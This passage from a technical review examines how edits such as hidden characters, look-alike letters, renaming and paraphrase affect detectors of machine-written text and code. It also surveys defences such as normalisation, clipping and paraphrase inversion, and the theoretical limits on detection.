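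| Deleting the comment | `//`, `how`, `many`, `above`, `k` | Probably falls | The code below loses a hint |
| Renaming | `cnt`, `a`, `k` and `c`, in ten places | Probably falls | Long or unusual names |
| Restructuring | The loop header, the comparison and the increment | Unclear | Depends on the balance of the changes |

Formatting replaces cramped spacing such as `i=0;i<a.length` with the spacing that most published Java code uses. If the tokenizer attaches a space to the symbol after it, `=` becomes a different token, and the number of tokens may barely change. If spaces are separate tokens, the formatter adds many that are easy to predict, which further lowers the mean surprisal per token.

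The comment is free prose in the middle of code. Shi and colleagues found that tokens in human-written comments were far less predictable than the average token in human-written code, so removing the comment lowers the mean surprisal of the remaining tokens. But `how many above k` also hints at the comparison two lines later, so removing it can make `k<a[i]` harder to predict.

The new name `countAbove` may well be more surprising than `cnt`, and it probably takes several tokens. But it makes `count`, `limit` and the comparison easier to predict, and `int count = 0` is one of the most common lines in Java. If the programmer had instead swapped the names `k` and `c`, the surprisal would probably have risen, as it did for shuffled names in the 2019 study.

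Restructuring gives the clearest example of how perplexity and total surprisal can move in opposite directions. In the old loop header, almost everything after `int i` is predictable: `= 0`, then `i <`, then a length and `i++`. Each of these tokens adds very little surprisal, which lowers the average. The new header, `int value : values`, is shorter and may well have a lower total, but it lacks those predictable tokens, so the mean, and with it perplexity, can rise. The other two changes lower the mean, because `value > limit` follows the usual order by putting the varying value first, and `count++` is the usual way to add one.

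The first three edits probably make this function more predictable, which a perplexity detector treats as evidence that a model wrote it. The function has fewer than a hundred tokens, so even moderate changes could move its score across a detection threshold. A programmer who prefers one-letter names and compact lines would make a model's tidy function less predictable.

The effects also depend on the order of the edits. The comment and the name `countAbove` give the scoring model much the same information, so deleting the comment affects the score more before the renaming than after it. To measure each edit's effect, a tester has to apply it alone to the original function, then score the combination separately.

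## Cleaning up the text or code before scoring it

The operator of a detector can rewrite inputs into a standard form before scoring them, for example by deleting invisible characters or printing every program in the same layout. Edits that changed only the invisible characters or the layout then can't affect the score. This rewriting is called normalisation, and the program that does it is a normaliser.

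### Why normalisation works

Let N be the normaliser, *x* a text and *x*′ an edited version of it:

if N(*x*′) = N(*x*), then score(N(*x*′)) = score(N(*x*))

If cleaning turns the original and edited versions of a text into the same string, both get the same score, whatever the scoring model or the length of the text. This applies to Binoculars, plain log-likelihood and trained classifiers. An operator can therefore test a normaliser without running a detector, by editing a collection of texts, cleaning both versions of each and counting how many pairs come out identical. Cleaning a text twice should also give the same result as cleaning it once. Otherwise, a text that someone has already cleaned will get a different score.

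The drawback is that the detector can't use any difference that the normaliser removes. A normaliser that turned every text into an empty string would protect against all edits but would also make detection impossible. A useful one removes what ordinary edits change and keeps enough of the differences between human and machine writing for the detector to tell them apart.

### Which edits have a standard form

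| What the edit changes | Standard form | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Delete them | Persian, Hindi and some emoji need them |
| Look-alike letters | Map them to Latin letters | Damages text in Greek or Cyrillic |
| Extra spaces | One space | Unsafe for code and tables |
| Code layout | Print the program in one fixed style | The file has to parse |
| Comments | Delete them | They may carry much of the evidence |
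| Names of local variables | Number them by first appearance | The names may carry evidence |
| Control flow | Only for chosen rewrites | No general method exists |
| Synonyms, paraphrase | None | |

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so no normaliser can handle every refactoring. A normaliser can still handle specific ones, for example by always rewriting `b >= a` as `a <= b` when both sides are plain variables.

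A normaliser for paraphrase would have to give the same output for every wording of the same content. But paraphrases preserve meaning only approximately, and the small shifts add up. If each text in a long chain of paraphrases had the same output as the next, the first and last would share it too, even if they no longer meant the same thing. A list of synonyms can fail on a single word, since "big" can become "large" in "a big house" but not in "my big sister". Even a program that extracted the exact meaning of a text would not help a likelihood score, because the score measures the choice of words.

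### Cleaning prose

The published normalisers differ in detail and order, but most of them include these steps:

1. Delete invisible formatting characters, such as zero-width spaces.
2. Replace look-alike letters with the Latin letters they imitate, using a table of pairs.
3. Apply NFKC, a Unicode procedure that converts variants of a character to the plain form, such as the full-width "Ａ" to "A".
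4. Replace every run of spaces with a single space.

NFKC can't replace the letter table, because the Cyrillic "а" is a separate letter in Unicode, not a variant of the Latin one. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, look-alike letters still made the RoBERTa classifier miss 41% of the machine texts after NFKC alone, while a letter table cut that share to 2%.

Shill and Nandi cleaned the edited RAID texts and scored them again at the old thresholds. Cleaning restored 97% of the texts with zero-width characters to the original, byte for byte. The other 3% differ only because their originals contained characters that NFKC changes, so cleaning the originals too should make these pairs match. Each of the nine detectors caught as many machine texts as before the edit. Log-likelihood's false-positive rate on texts with zero-width characters fell from 98.5% back to 1.0%.

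Cleanup exactly restored only 31% of the texts with look-alike letters, because the table was missing one letter. RAID's edit replaces a capital "I" with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, and the table contains only the Greek one. After cleanup, detectors still caught between 86% and 104% as many machine texts as they did when the text was unedited, depending on the detector.

Extra spaces need a separate cleaning step. Without it, Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 caught only 23% as many machine texts after the spaces were added as before, and the RoBERTa classifier caught none. Merging the spaces raised these figures to 99% and 90%.

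Cui and colleagues tested a similar normaliser, with 37 letters and 7 punctuation marks in its table, at their stricter FPR of 0.1%. After cleaning, Binoculars' detections rose from 1 to 31 of 50 texts with zero-width spaces (2.0% to 62.0%) and from 2 to 27 of 48 texts with look-alike letters (4.2% to 56.3%). It caught 75.5% of unedited texts, but those were a different and equally small set, so chance could explain much of the difference. Cleaning added no false flags on human texts and took less than a millisecond per document.

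Cleaning did not change detection when the edits left only ordinary characters in the text. After cleaning, Binoculars still detected only 14.5% of the machine texts with swapped synonyms and 45.9% of the paraphrased ones, so Cui and colleagues add a learned correction to the cleaned score.

These results also affect how to read older robustness tests. Shill and Nandi point out that a detector's published score on texts with hidden characters mostly reflects whether the tester cleaned the texts first.

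The result also depends on the threshold. The difference in thresholds alone can explain why zero-width characters lowered Binoculars' detection rate for Cui and colleagues but raised it for Shill and Nandi, although the implementations may differ too. If the ratios of the edited machine texts follow a bell curve around their average of 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.024, Binoculars would flag about 2% of them at Cui and colleagues' threshold of about 0.80 and about 79% at Shill and Nandi's threshold of 0.869. These shares almost exactly match what the two studies found.

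### How long the letter table should be

Shill and Nandi selected 47 pairs of look-alike characters and compared them with the Unicode Consortium's much longer list on the same texts.

| | 47 selected pairs | Unicode's full list |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that lead to a basic Latin character | 47 | 1,861 |
| Replaced characters restored, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Replaced characters restored, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
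| Unedited RAID texts altered | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Detectors that flagged more unedited human texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list restores more characters but damages more clean text. It maps many different characters to the same letter, so a look-alike of capital "I" can come back as a lower-case "l". It was designed to check whether two strings, such as domain names, look alike, which doesn't require readable output. On RAID, the short table restored log-likelihood detection to 93% of its original level, compared with 86% for the full list. For Binoculars, the short table restored 97% and the full list 98%.

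Shill and Nandi chose the short table's pairs to cover the characters that RAID's edit uses, which gave the table an advantage on RAID. On DetectRL, it missed more than a third of the replaced characters. An operator who doesn't know which characters to expect could start with the short table, log any other non-Latin letters in otherwise Latin words, and add pairs as needed. Restricting the replacements to these mixed words would also protect names and quotations in Greek or Russian.

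The number of characters the normaliser changed is worth recording, since a text full of Cyrillic letters inside English words is suspicious in itself. Zero-width characters are weaker evidence, because text copied from a web page can contain them.

### Cleaning the texts a detector learns from

A zero-shot detector has no training texts, so the operator only has to clean the texts to be scored and the human texts that set the threshold. With a trained detector, the operator also has to decide whether to clean the training data. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tried all four combinations of cleaned and uncleaned training and test texts with a classifier, and measured its TPR on RAID's hidden test set.

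| Training texts | Texts to be scored | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5% |
| Cleaned | Not cleaned | 79.5% |
| Not cleaned | Not cleaned | 93.8% |
| Not cleaned | Cleaned | 96.6% |

Cleaning the training data turned many edited texts back into exact copies of their originals, and routine deduplication then deleted them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 RAID texts to 1,223. A classifier trained on the remaining texts, which had no hidden characters, failed on texts that had them.

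Mady and colleagues report that cleaning raised detection from 11.05% to 96.98% for texts with look-alike letters, and from 1.12% to 96.98% for texts with zero-width spaces. The starting values fit only the classifier trained on cleaned texts and tested on uncleaned ones, because the other averages are too high for detection to have been almost zero on two of the twelve kinds of text. For a classifier trained on edited texts, cleaning before scoring added about three percentage points overall.

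### Normalising code

For code, the steps that merge spaces or replace letters are risky, because they can break indentation or change the contents of strings. A parser offers a safer way:

1. Parse the file into a syntax tree, the structure that a compiler builds from the code.
2. Delete the comments, or keep them if the detector needs them.
3. Rename parameters and local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, in order of first appearance. Leave any name that other code may use, such as those of public functions, imported modules and object attributes.
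4. Print the tree in one fixed layout.
5. Compile the result and run its tests.
6. Set a new threshold on human files that have gone through the same steps.

Printing comes after renaming because formatters that wrap long lines would otherwise break them in different places depending on the length of the names. Printing from the syntax tree removes more layout differences than running an ordinary formatter. Black, the Python formatter that Oedingen and colleagues used, keeps some of the author's blank lines, so two versions of a function can still differ after formatting. Many syntax trees leave out comments, however, so an operator who wants to keep them needs a parser that records them.

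Cleanup shifts the scores of all files, so the threshold has to change. Names like `v0`, for example, are rare in the code that scoring models were trained on.

Here is the output for the hastily written Java function `cnt`, which counts the numbers above a limit:

```java
static int cnt(int[] v0, int v1) {
    int v2 = 0;
    for (int v3 = 0; v3 < v0.length; v3++) {
        if (v1 < v0[v3]) v2 = v2 + 1;
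    }
    return v2;
}
```

Reformatting the original, deleting its comment or giving its variables better names doesn't change the normalised output, so these edits can no longer change the score. Renaming the method to `countAbove` still can, because the normaliser must keep the method's name. The simplified loop also still differs after normalisation, with `for (int v3 : v0)` and `v2++` in place of the longer forms.

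In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) built a normaliser of this kind for Python to study whether language models recognise their own code. It also removes type hints and docstrings, the descriptions at the start of functions. All but four of 3,084 model-written solutions to short exercises could be parsed, and for the five models whose results are listed, normalising did not change whether any solution passed its tests. The normaliser took several attempts to get right. An early version missed the names of nested functions, and a later one broke imports inside function bodies, so the tests in step 5 are well worth running.

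Files that don't parse, such as fragments pasted into a form, can still go through Xu and colleagues' light reformatting, which tidies line ends and blank lines but leaves indentation unchanged.

### What normalisation removes from code

Based on the token comparison for CodeLlama, making the layout uniform and deleting comments should reduce a detector's accuracy much more than renaming variables. A uniform layout would affect DetectCodeGPT the most, because it relies on irregular spacing.

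In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) measured how much detection worsens when comments are deleted from both human and machine code. The table shows the AUROC of plain log-likelihood on short Python exercises, with CodeLlama-13B as the scoring model.

| Generator | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|---|
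| CodeGemma-7B | 0.827 | 0.677 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.811 | 0.719 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.742 | 0.729 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Average of all seven generators | 0.757 | 0.710 |

Removing comments lowers detection performance by anywhere from almost nothing to 15 points, probably because some generators comment much more than others. On a second collection, with longer contest problems, the average fell only from 0.643 to 0.639. These generators are old, and even the better results are too weak for decisions about individual files. The trained ratio of Xu and colleagues, tested on code from current models, lost more than half of its detections at a 1% false positive rate when comments were left out.

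A compromise is to let the scoring model read the comments but leave their tokens out of the average. Ashkenazi and colleagues do this in their detector, which first has a model guess the task behind the code. Counting the comment tokens would have lowered its AUROC on the contest problems from 0.901 to 0.872. But rewriting a comment can still change the score, because it changes how predictable the code below it is.

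Normalisation can also make different programs identical. Barkhordar and Thapa paired solutions by different models to the same exercise. At most 2% of the pairs matched before normalisation, but 26% to 33% matched afterwards for three of the model pairings, and no detector could tell the matching solutions apart. The programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and longer files would match far less often.

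Deleting comments may help in some collections, because it removes the licence headers that make human files look predictable. None of these studies applied the whole cleanup procedure to human and machine files before scoring their likelihood, so its net effect is unknown.

### Paraphrasing every text before scoring it

Since paraphrase has no standard form, Shill and Nandi instead had the detector paraphrase every incoming text and score the result. Someone who wants to evade a detector can adjust a text until it passes, but can't control how a paraphraser will then change it. They tested this on 100 human and 100 machine texts from RAID, with five paraphrases of each, and repeated the test with machine texts that a paraphraser had already rewritten once.

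| Fast-DetectGPT | Scored directly | Paraphrased first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, human texts | −0.24 | −1.68 |
| Mean score, machine texts | 4.56 | −0.50 |
| AUROC, unedited machine texts | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, machine texts already paraphrased once | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The gap between the two averages shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, so the extra paraphrasing removed three quarters of it. Log-likelihood did even worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.63. A paraphraser turns a text and its edited version into two different outputs, so it isn't a normaliser. The operator therefore has no guarantee that the score will stay the same, and loses much of the original wording that the score depends on.

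## Making a detector less sensitive to edits, and the limits on this

Normalisation can't remove the effect of synonyms or paraphrase, because these edits have no standard form. Researchers have therefore tried to build detectors whose scores change less when someone rewords a text. These designs can only help a detector use the evidence that remains after an edit.

### Limiting what one token can contribute

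Because surprisal has no upper limit, Li and colleagues use clipping, which replaces every token score beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself before averaging as usual. For Binoculars, they clip only the actual surprisals.

The cap also affects rare words that human writers chose themselves. The table compares the earlier example, a 100-token machine text to which an editor added five rare words of 7 nats each, with two hypothetical human texts. Each text has a total expected surprisal of 250 nats. The cap is 4 nats, and only the rare words exceed it.

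| Text | Binoculars ratio, no cap | Binoculars ratio, cap of 4 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Machine text, five rare words added | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Human text, two rare words | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Human text, ten rare words | 1.04 | 0.92 |

The cap widens the gap between the machine text and the first human text from 0.12 to 0.16, but it halves the gap to the second. In their analysis, Li and colleagues similarly find that capping increases the separation they can guarantee only if the share of edited tokens is larger than the share of human tokens that the cap affects.

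They tested clipping on two sets of texts, using thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate. The first set was machine-written texts with parts replaced by human passages, and the second was the edited machine texts in RAID. The table shows the share of machine texts detected without and with clipping.

| Detector | Unedited | 20% replaced with human passages | RAID, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
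| Log-likelihood | 62.6% → 59.7% | 9.2% → 16.8% | 27.9% → 27.9% |
| LRR | 71.2% → 67.7% | 22.3% → 48.5% | 38.8% → 48.1% |
| Binoculars | 92.0% → 92.5% | 58.8% → 85.7% | 80.8% → 80.8% |

With clipping, Binoculars gained 27 points on texts with human passages and nothing on paraphrased ones. Clipping can only help where a few tokens have extreme scores, and a paraphraser's words usually fit their context too well to score that way.

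On RAID, Li and colleagues tuned the clipping limit separately for each kind or degree of editing, which an operator can't do without knowing how a text was edited. Even so, Binoculars gained less than one point in every case they list. They edited only machine texts, so the results don't show how clipping affects edited human texts. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues applied their own version of clipping to cleaned text, and Binoculars' detection rate at a 0.1% FPR rose from 50.5% to 53.2%.

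### Adding a learned correction

NormDetect, the detector that Cui and colleagues propose, keeps the Binoculars score of the cleaned text and adds a small trained classifier. The classifier is a logistic regression on eight statistics from the same two forward passes. They include the average surprisal, how much the surprisal varies from token to token, and the length of the text. Each kind of text, such as news or recipes, has its own classifier. The two parts then go into a weighted sum:

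NormDetect score = (1 − κ) × Binoculars score + κ × classifier output

Before adding the two parts, the detector puts them on the same scale and reverses the sign of the Binoculars ratio, so that high values point to machine text. Cui and colleagues chose the weight κ on the training texts. They set it to 0.4, which gave the highest TPR among the weights that kept the FPR at or below 0.5% in each of five subsets.

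At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, NormDetect caught 55.5% of the machine texts, compared with 50.5% for Binoculars on cleaned text. The 95% interval for the gain is 3.0 to 7.2 points. On paraphrased texts, the share rose from 45.9% to 56.8%. The classifier mostly affects borderline cases. It added 36 of the 600 machine texts to those caught and lost 6, and all 42 had Binoculars scores close to the threshold. On its own, the classifier did slightly worse than Binoculars.

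NormDetect needs labelled training texts and information about what kind of text it is scoring. With one classifier for all kinds, the detection rate dropped by 11 points. NormDetect's gain in detection rate also depends on the scoring models. The gain was 13 points with a Gemma-4-12B pair, but from a starting rate of only 1.3%. It disappeared with two other recent models when both detectors flagged the same number of human texts.

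A conventional trained classifier did much better in the same study. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a general language model, on the same training texts, and it caught 82.8%. They exclude it from their main comparison because they require the upper bound on the false positive rate to be at most 1% for every kind of text. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 2 of 521 human reviews, which gives a bound of 1.20%. Binoculars flagged one of the 521 and passed with a bound of 0.91%. Each detector flagged 7 of the 7,521 human texts overall, and two flags among 1,000 reviews would have been within the limit.

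A stronger reason for caution about the 82.8% is that the training texts came from the same benchmark as the test texts, with the same generators and edits. DeBERTa caught 97 of the 98 machine texts with hidden characters, so it may have learned to treat such characters as a sign of machine authorship. On cleaned text, its overall detection rate was 77.8%.

### Comparing perplexity before and after shuffling

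*Luminol-AIDetect*, by La Cava and Tagarelli, compares a text with a shuffled copy of itself. Their hypothesis is that shuffling disrupts machine text more than human text, because a language model makes each token fit closely with what came before. The method has four steps:

1. Shuffle the sentences within each paragraph. If a paragraph has only one sentence, shuffle its words.
2. Compute the perplexity of the original and of the shuffled copy with GPT-Neo.
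3. Combine the two values into five features: their sum, difference, ratio, log-ratio and percentage change.
4. For each feature, check whether the value is more typical of human or of machine texts of that kind, and take a majority vote.

The fourth step relies on probability curves fitted in advance to known human and machine texts. The five votes aren't independent, because the ratio determines both the log-ratio and the percentage change. These three features carry the same information and can form a majority by themselves.

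La Cava and Tagarelli report that the method flagged 0.1% of human texts. The next table shows the share of edited machine texts from RAID that three detectors missed.

| Edit | Luminol-AIDetect | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.6% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Zero-width spaces | 0.2% | 40.8% | 96.6% |
| Synonyms | 31.6% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Paraphrase | 18.7% | 13.8% | 17.1% |

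The method did far better than the other two on hidden characters and synonyms, and slightly worse on paraphrase. But the test edited only the machine texts. Hidden characters can push perplexity far outside the range of the texts used to fit the curves, and the vote then depends on which curve is higher there. Human texts with the same characters might be classified the same way.

Cui and colleagues could not reproduce the low error rate. No code was available, so they rebuilt the method from its description and fitted the curves to their own training texts. The majority vote flagged 14.2% of human texts. When they replaced the vote with a continuous score and set a threshold for a 0.1% FPR, the method caught 12.2% of machine texts. It also flagged 26 of 7,521 human texts, more than any other detector in their main comparison. The difference in training texts may explain part of this disagreement.

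### Rewriting code and measuring the change

For code, Ye, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, do not use token probabilities. They have a language model explain a program and rewrite it, and then measure how similar the new version is to the original. They expect a model to change less in code that a model wrote, because that code already follows the patterns models tend to produce. The detector deletes comments and blank lines first, so edits to these have no effect. A separate model trained to compare programs measures the similarity, which is averaged over up to eight rewrites.

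With CodeLlama as the rewriting model, the average AUROC was 0.80 on contest-style Python problems and 0.82 on short exercises, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for log-rank, the best likelihood score. The code came from CodeLlama, StarChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these results don't show whether the method works on code from current models. Ye and colleagues don't report TPR at a low FPR.

When Ye and colleagues replaced half of the names in machine-written programs with meaningless ones such as `var1`, every detector they tested, including their own, performed close to chance. In their method, the rewriting model tends to put meaningful names back, which makes the rewritten program less similar to the edited one. It would presumably do the same to human code, so the loss might be smaller in a test that renamed both human and machine code.

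Cleanup by a language model is probably a bigger problem for ordinary users. If a programmer has asked a model to clean up a hand-written file, a second model will change less of it, so the file will look machine-written.

### Training on edited examples

A trained detector can learn from edited examples. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* uses the search program that fooled the classifier CodeGPTSensor to edit the functions in the classifier's training set. Each edited function keeps its original label, human or machine. Training then continues for one pass on the original and edited functions together, which produces CodeGPTSensor+.

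| Test functions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Java, unedited | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Java, edited | 0.325 | 0.944 |
| Python, unedited | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Python, edited | 0.260 | 0.969 |

The extra training barely reduces performance on unedited code. Its effect on the false positive rate (FPR), calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall, differs between the two languages. For edited Python functions, the FPR falls from nearly 100% to about 4%. For edited Java functions, it rises from about 4% to about 13%, while recall rises from 6.5% to 97.4%.

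The same program produced the edits for training and for testing, so the test measures resistance to familiar edits. When the researchers compared four such programs, classifiers generally did best on edits from the program they had trained with. The search program cannot split a function in two or replace a loop with a library call. All the machine-written functions came from the April 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

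In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for code from models they prompted or trained to write like people. Most existing detectors failed on this code, but adding a modest amount of it to a detector's training data largely fixed the problem.

Developers could also train the two-adapter ratio for code on edited examples, but they would have to add edited files to both the human and the machine training sets. If a certain edit appears only in the machine examples, the detector can learn to treat that edit as a sign of machine-written code.

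### Undoing a paraphrase

Paraphrasing models change text in somewhat predictable ways, so another model can learn to guess the original. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) trained the language model Mistral-7B on pairs of paraphrases and originals to reconstruct the original from the paraphrase, a task they call paraphrase inversion. A classifier first predicts whether a text is a paraphrase. If it predicts that it is, the inversion model generates several candidate originals, and an ordinary detector scores the one whose style differs most from the paraphrase.

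The test texts were unedited human texts, paraphrased human texts and paraphrased machine texts. The paraphrased human texts counted as human, so the test is harder than one that paraphrases only the machine texts. The table gives the AUROC without and with inversion.

| Texts | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.66 → 0.84 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.91 |
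| Film reviews | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.89 |

The system depends on recognising paraphrases, but its classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on Reddit comments and only 0.67 on abstracts. A simpler method, which counts the changes the inversion model makes, had an F1 of 0.52 on abstracts, and using it lowered Binoculars' AUROC there from 0.92 to 0.86. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that human-written originals were much harder to recover than machine-written ones. Their main results don't include the TPR at a low FPR, so an operator can't tell from them how many writers the system would wrongly flag.

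*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, uses inversion to train a model of writing style. A language model again has to reconstruct a human text from its paraphrase, but it also receives two numerical summaries of the original. One captures the meaning and stays fixed, while the other changes during training and learns to capture what the paraphrase altered, which is mostly style.

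The system detects machine text by comparing a new text's style summary with those of a few known samples from a suspected generator. With five samples, it scored 96 on a version of AUROC that counts only thresholds with an FPR of at most 1%. Binoculars scored 69, and the weakest detectors scored 50. The system's score fell as Rivera Soto and colleagues paraphrased more of the test texts, but it fell much less when the known samples included paraphrased ones.

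### The distance between human and machine text

Every design so far still fails on some edits. To see whether a better one could succeed, it helps to ask what the best possible detector could do. Let M(x) be the probability that a machine source produces the text x, and H(x) the probability that a human source does. The total variation distance between the two sources is:

TV(M, H) = ½ × Σ |M(x) − H(x)|, summed over every possible text x

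The total variation distance (TV) between two sources of text is 0 if they produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text can come from both. It is the largest difference between true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) that any detector can reach. At a given FPR, the TPR can therefore be at most FPR + TV, capped at 100%.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* turns this into a bound on AUROC:

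AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The bound follows from plotting TPR against FPR. The highest possible curve starts at a TPR of TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area above the curve is a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV, so the area under it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals the bound.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
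| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Nobody can calculate this distance for real writing, because that would require the probability of every possible text. But the bound can be rearranged to show that the distance is at least 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)), apart from sampling error in the measured AUROC.

A low AUROC, however, does not show that the distance is small. The six likelihood scores had AUROCs below 0.5 on the code files that recent models wrote from a specification, but the two-adapter ratio reached 0.964 on the same files. The distance between these human and machine files must therefore be at least 0.73, and the likelihood scores failed because they measured the wrong property of the files.

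The best possible detector compares M(x) with H(x) directly and flags a text if the machine source is sufficiently more likely to have produced it. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, use this likelihood ratio as the standard for their analysis. Real detectors can only approximate it.

### Many texts from one source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues responded to the bound by arguing that a detector can tell even very similar sources apart if it has enough independent samples from one of them. The bound still holds, but the distance between two large collections of texts can be close to 1 even when the distance between two single texts is small.

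If the distance is 0.1, some feature must be 10 percentage points more common in machine texts than in human texts, for example 60% against 50%. A single text with this feature is only weak evidence of its source. Among 100 texts from one source, about 60 will have the feature if the source is a machine and about 50 if it is human, so a cut-off at 55 misidentifies the source roughly one time in six. With 1,000 texts and a cut-off at 550, the error rate is below one in a thousand.

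Wu and colleagues derive how many sentences a detector needs. For independent sentences, the number grows at least in proportion to:

ln( 1 / (1 − A) ) / ( (1 − α)² × δ² )

Here A is the target AUROC, δ is the distance between single human and machine sentences, and α is the share of a machine text's sentences that are indistinguishable from human ones. Halving δ quadruples the required number, as does an edit that raises α from zero to one half. Sentences in a real text also depend on one another, which raises the number further.

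Combining many texts helps someone checking an account with thousands of posts more than a teacher with one essay. It also requires that all the texts come from the same source, and a student may write one essay alone and the next with a model. Adding texts doesn't correct a poor score either. On code where human files are more predictable than AI files, averaging log-likelihood over many files would make the wrong verdict more certain.

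Edits can also reduce the distance between AI and human text to zero, and then no number of texts is enough to tell them apart. Li and colleagues calculate when this becomes possible. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, while a human writer uses each half of the time. If an editor replaces one in six of the model's words, chosen at random, with the second word, the first word's share falls from 60% to 50%, exactly matching the human writer's.

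In general, an editor can do this if the share of replaced tokens, ε, is large enough:

ε ≥ 1 − 1/R

R is the largest ratio, across all tokens and contexts, of the machine's probability to that of the human source easiest to imitate. In the example, R is 60/50 = 1.2, so ε has to be at least one sixth. Li and colleagues prove that below this limit, tests exist whose error rates approach zero as the text gets longer. This agrees with Chakraborty and colleagues, but the tests require knowing how people write and how much of the text is edited. The limit also assumes an editor who picks the replacements perfectly. Ordinary editors don't, so their edits will usually leave more evidence.

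### Why an edit cannot create evidence

Some edits, like a formatter's, apply to human and machine texts alike. Let K(y|x) be the probability that such an edit turns the text x into y. For a formatter, this is always 0 or 1, and for a paraphraser it can be anything in between. The edited machine source then produces y with probability M′(y) = Σ K(y|x) × M(x), summed over x, and H′(y) follows in the same way. The new distance is:

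TV(M′, H′) = ½ × Σ over y of | Σ over x of K(y|x) × (M(x) − H(x)) | ≤ ½ × Σ over x of |M(x) − H(x)| = TV(M, H)

The inequality holds because an edit can turn different texts into the same one. If one original was more typical of machines and the other of people, the differences partly cancel. The total difference can't grow, because the probabilities K(y|x) for each original text sum to 1. This is a case of the data processing inequality, under which processing data can't add information about its source.

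A second argument extends this to every threshold. An operator with the unedited texts could apply the edit to each of them and then run any detector for edited texts, getting the same TPR and FPR. At any FPR, the best possible detector for unedited texts is therefore at least as good as the best one for edited texts.

Deleting parts of a file before scoring it can still improve an imperfect detector. Suppose two machine-written files have mean log-likelihoods of −0.8 and −0.9, and two human-written files have −0.5 and −1.1. The −0.5 is due to a long, predictable licence header. The machine-written file has the higher value in two of the four possible machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. If a script deletes licence headers from all the files, the first human-written file might drop to −1.0, which would raise the AUROC to 1. The best possible detector would gain nothing from the deletion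 and might lose a clue, because only a human-written file had a header.

The argument also applies to any processing a detector does on its input. Shuffling, rewriting and paraphrase inversion use only the text, so they add no evidence about who wrote it. The inversion model adds information about how paraphrasers work, which the best possible detector would already use. Its gains show that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did not use all the evidence in the paraphrased texts.

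If the edit depends on who wrote the text, the inequality no longer applies. For instance, if only people hiding machine text insert zero-width characters, those characters become evidence that a machine wrote the text. A detector that relies on them will fail once human writers' texts contain them too.

### Which edits cost nothing to ignore

A detector can ignore an edit without losing evidence if it can restore the original exactly. It can do this almost exactly for zero-width characters in English prose, and for look-alike letters if its table for converting them back is complete. It also loses no evidence if the feature changed by the edit adds nothing to what the rest of the text provides. For example, if a company runs the same formatter on every file, the layout no longer helps identify the author, so a detector may as well ignore it.

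Other edits remove something that the detector can't get back.

| Edit | Evidence that remains | Evidence that no design recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatting code | Names, comments and structure | The author's own layout |
| Renaming variables | Layout, comments and structure | The original names |
| Deleting comments | The code | The comments' wording and placement |
| Replacing a few words | All the other words | The original choice at those places |
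| Paraphrasing the whole text | Content, order of ideas and some wording | Most of the original wording |

An edit weakens detection more when the text it changes held more of the evidence. For code from current models, deleting comments is probably among the most damaging edits in the table, since the two-adapter ratio lost more than half of its detections without them. Replacing a few words should have little effect, because the other words keep their evidence and clipping can stop the new ones from outweighing it.

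A single paraphrase doesn't remove all the evidence a detector can use. When Shill and Nandi ran both human and machine texts through DIPPER, Binoculars still had an AUROC of 0.81. By the bound above, the distance between the two paraphrased groups was at least 0.38, so a better detector may still be able to tell them apart more accurately. But the result comes from older generators and one paraphraser, so it doesn't show how much evidence would remain after a stronger rewrite.

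## What a score can show about who wrote a text

A detector's error rates describe groups of texts whose authors are known. An examiner, such as a teacher or an editor, has a single text by an unknown author and wants the probability that a model wrote it. Calculating that probability with Bayes' rule also requires an estimate of how likely machine authorship was before the score was known.

### From error rates to a probability

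Let M be the hypothesis that a model wrote the text and H the hypothesis that a person did. After a flag, the odds are:

P(M | flag) / P(H | flag) = ( P(M) / P(H) ) × ( TPR / FPR )

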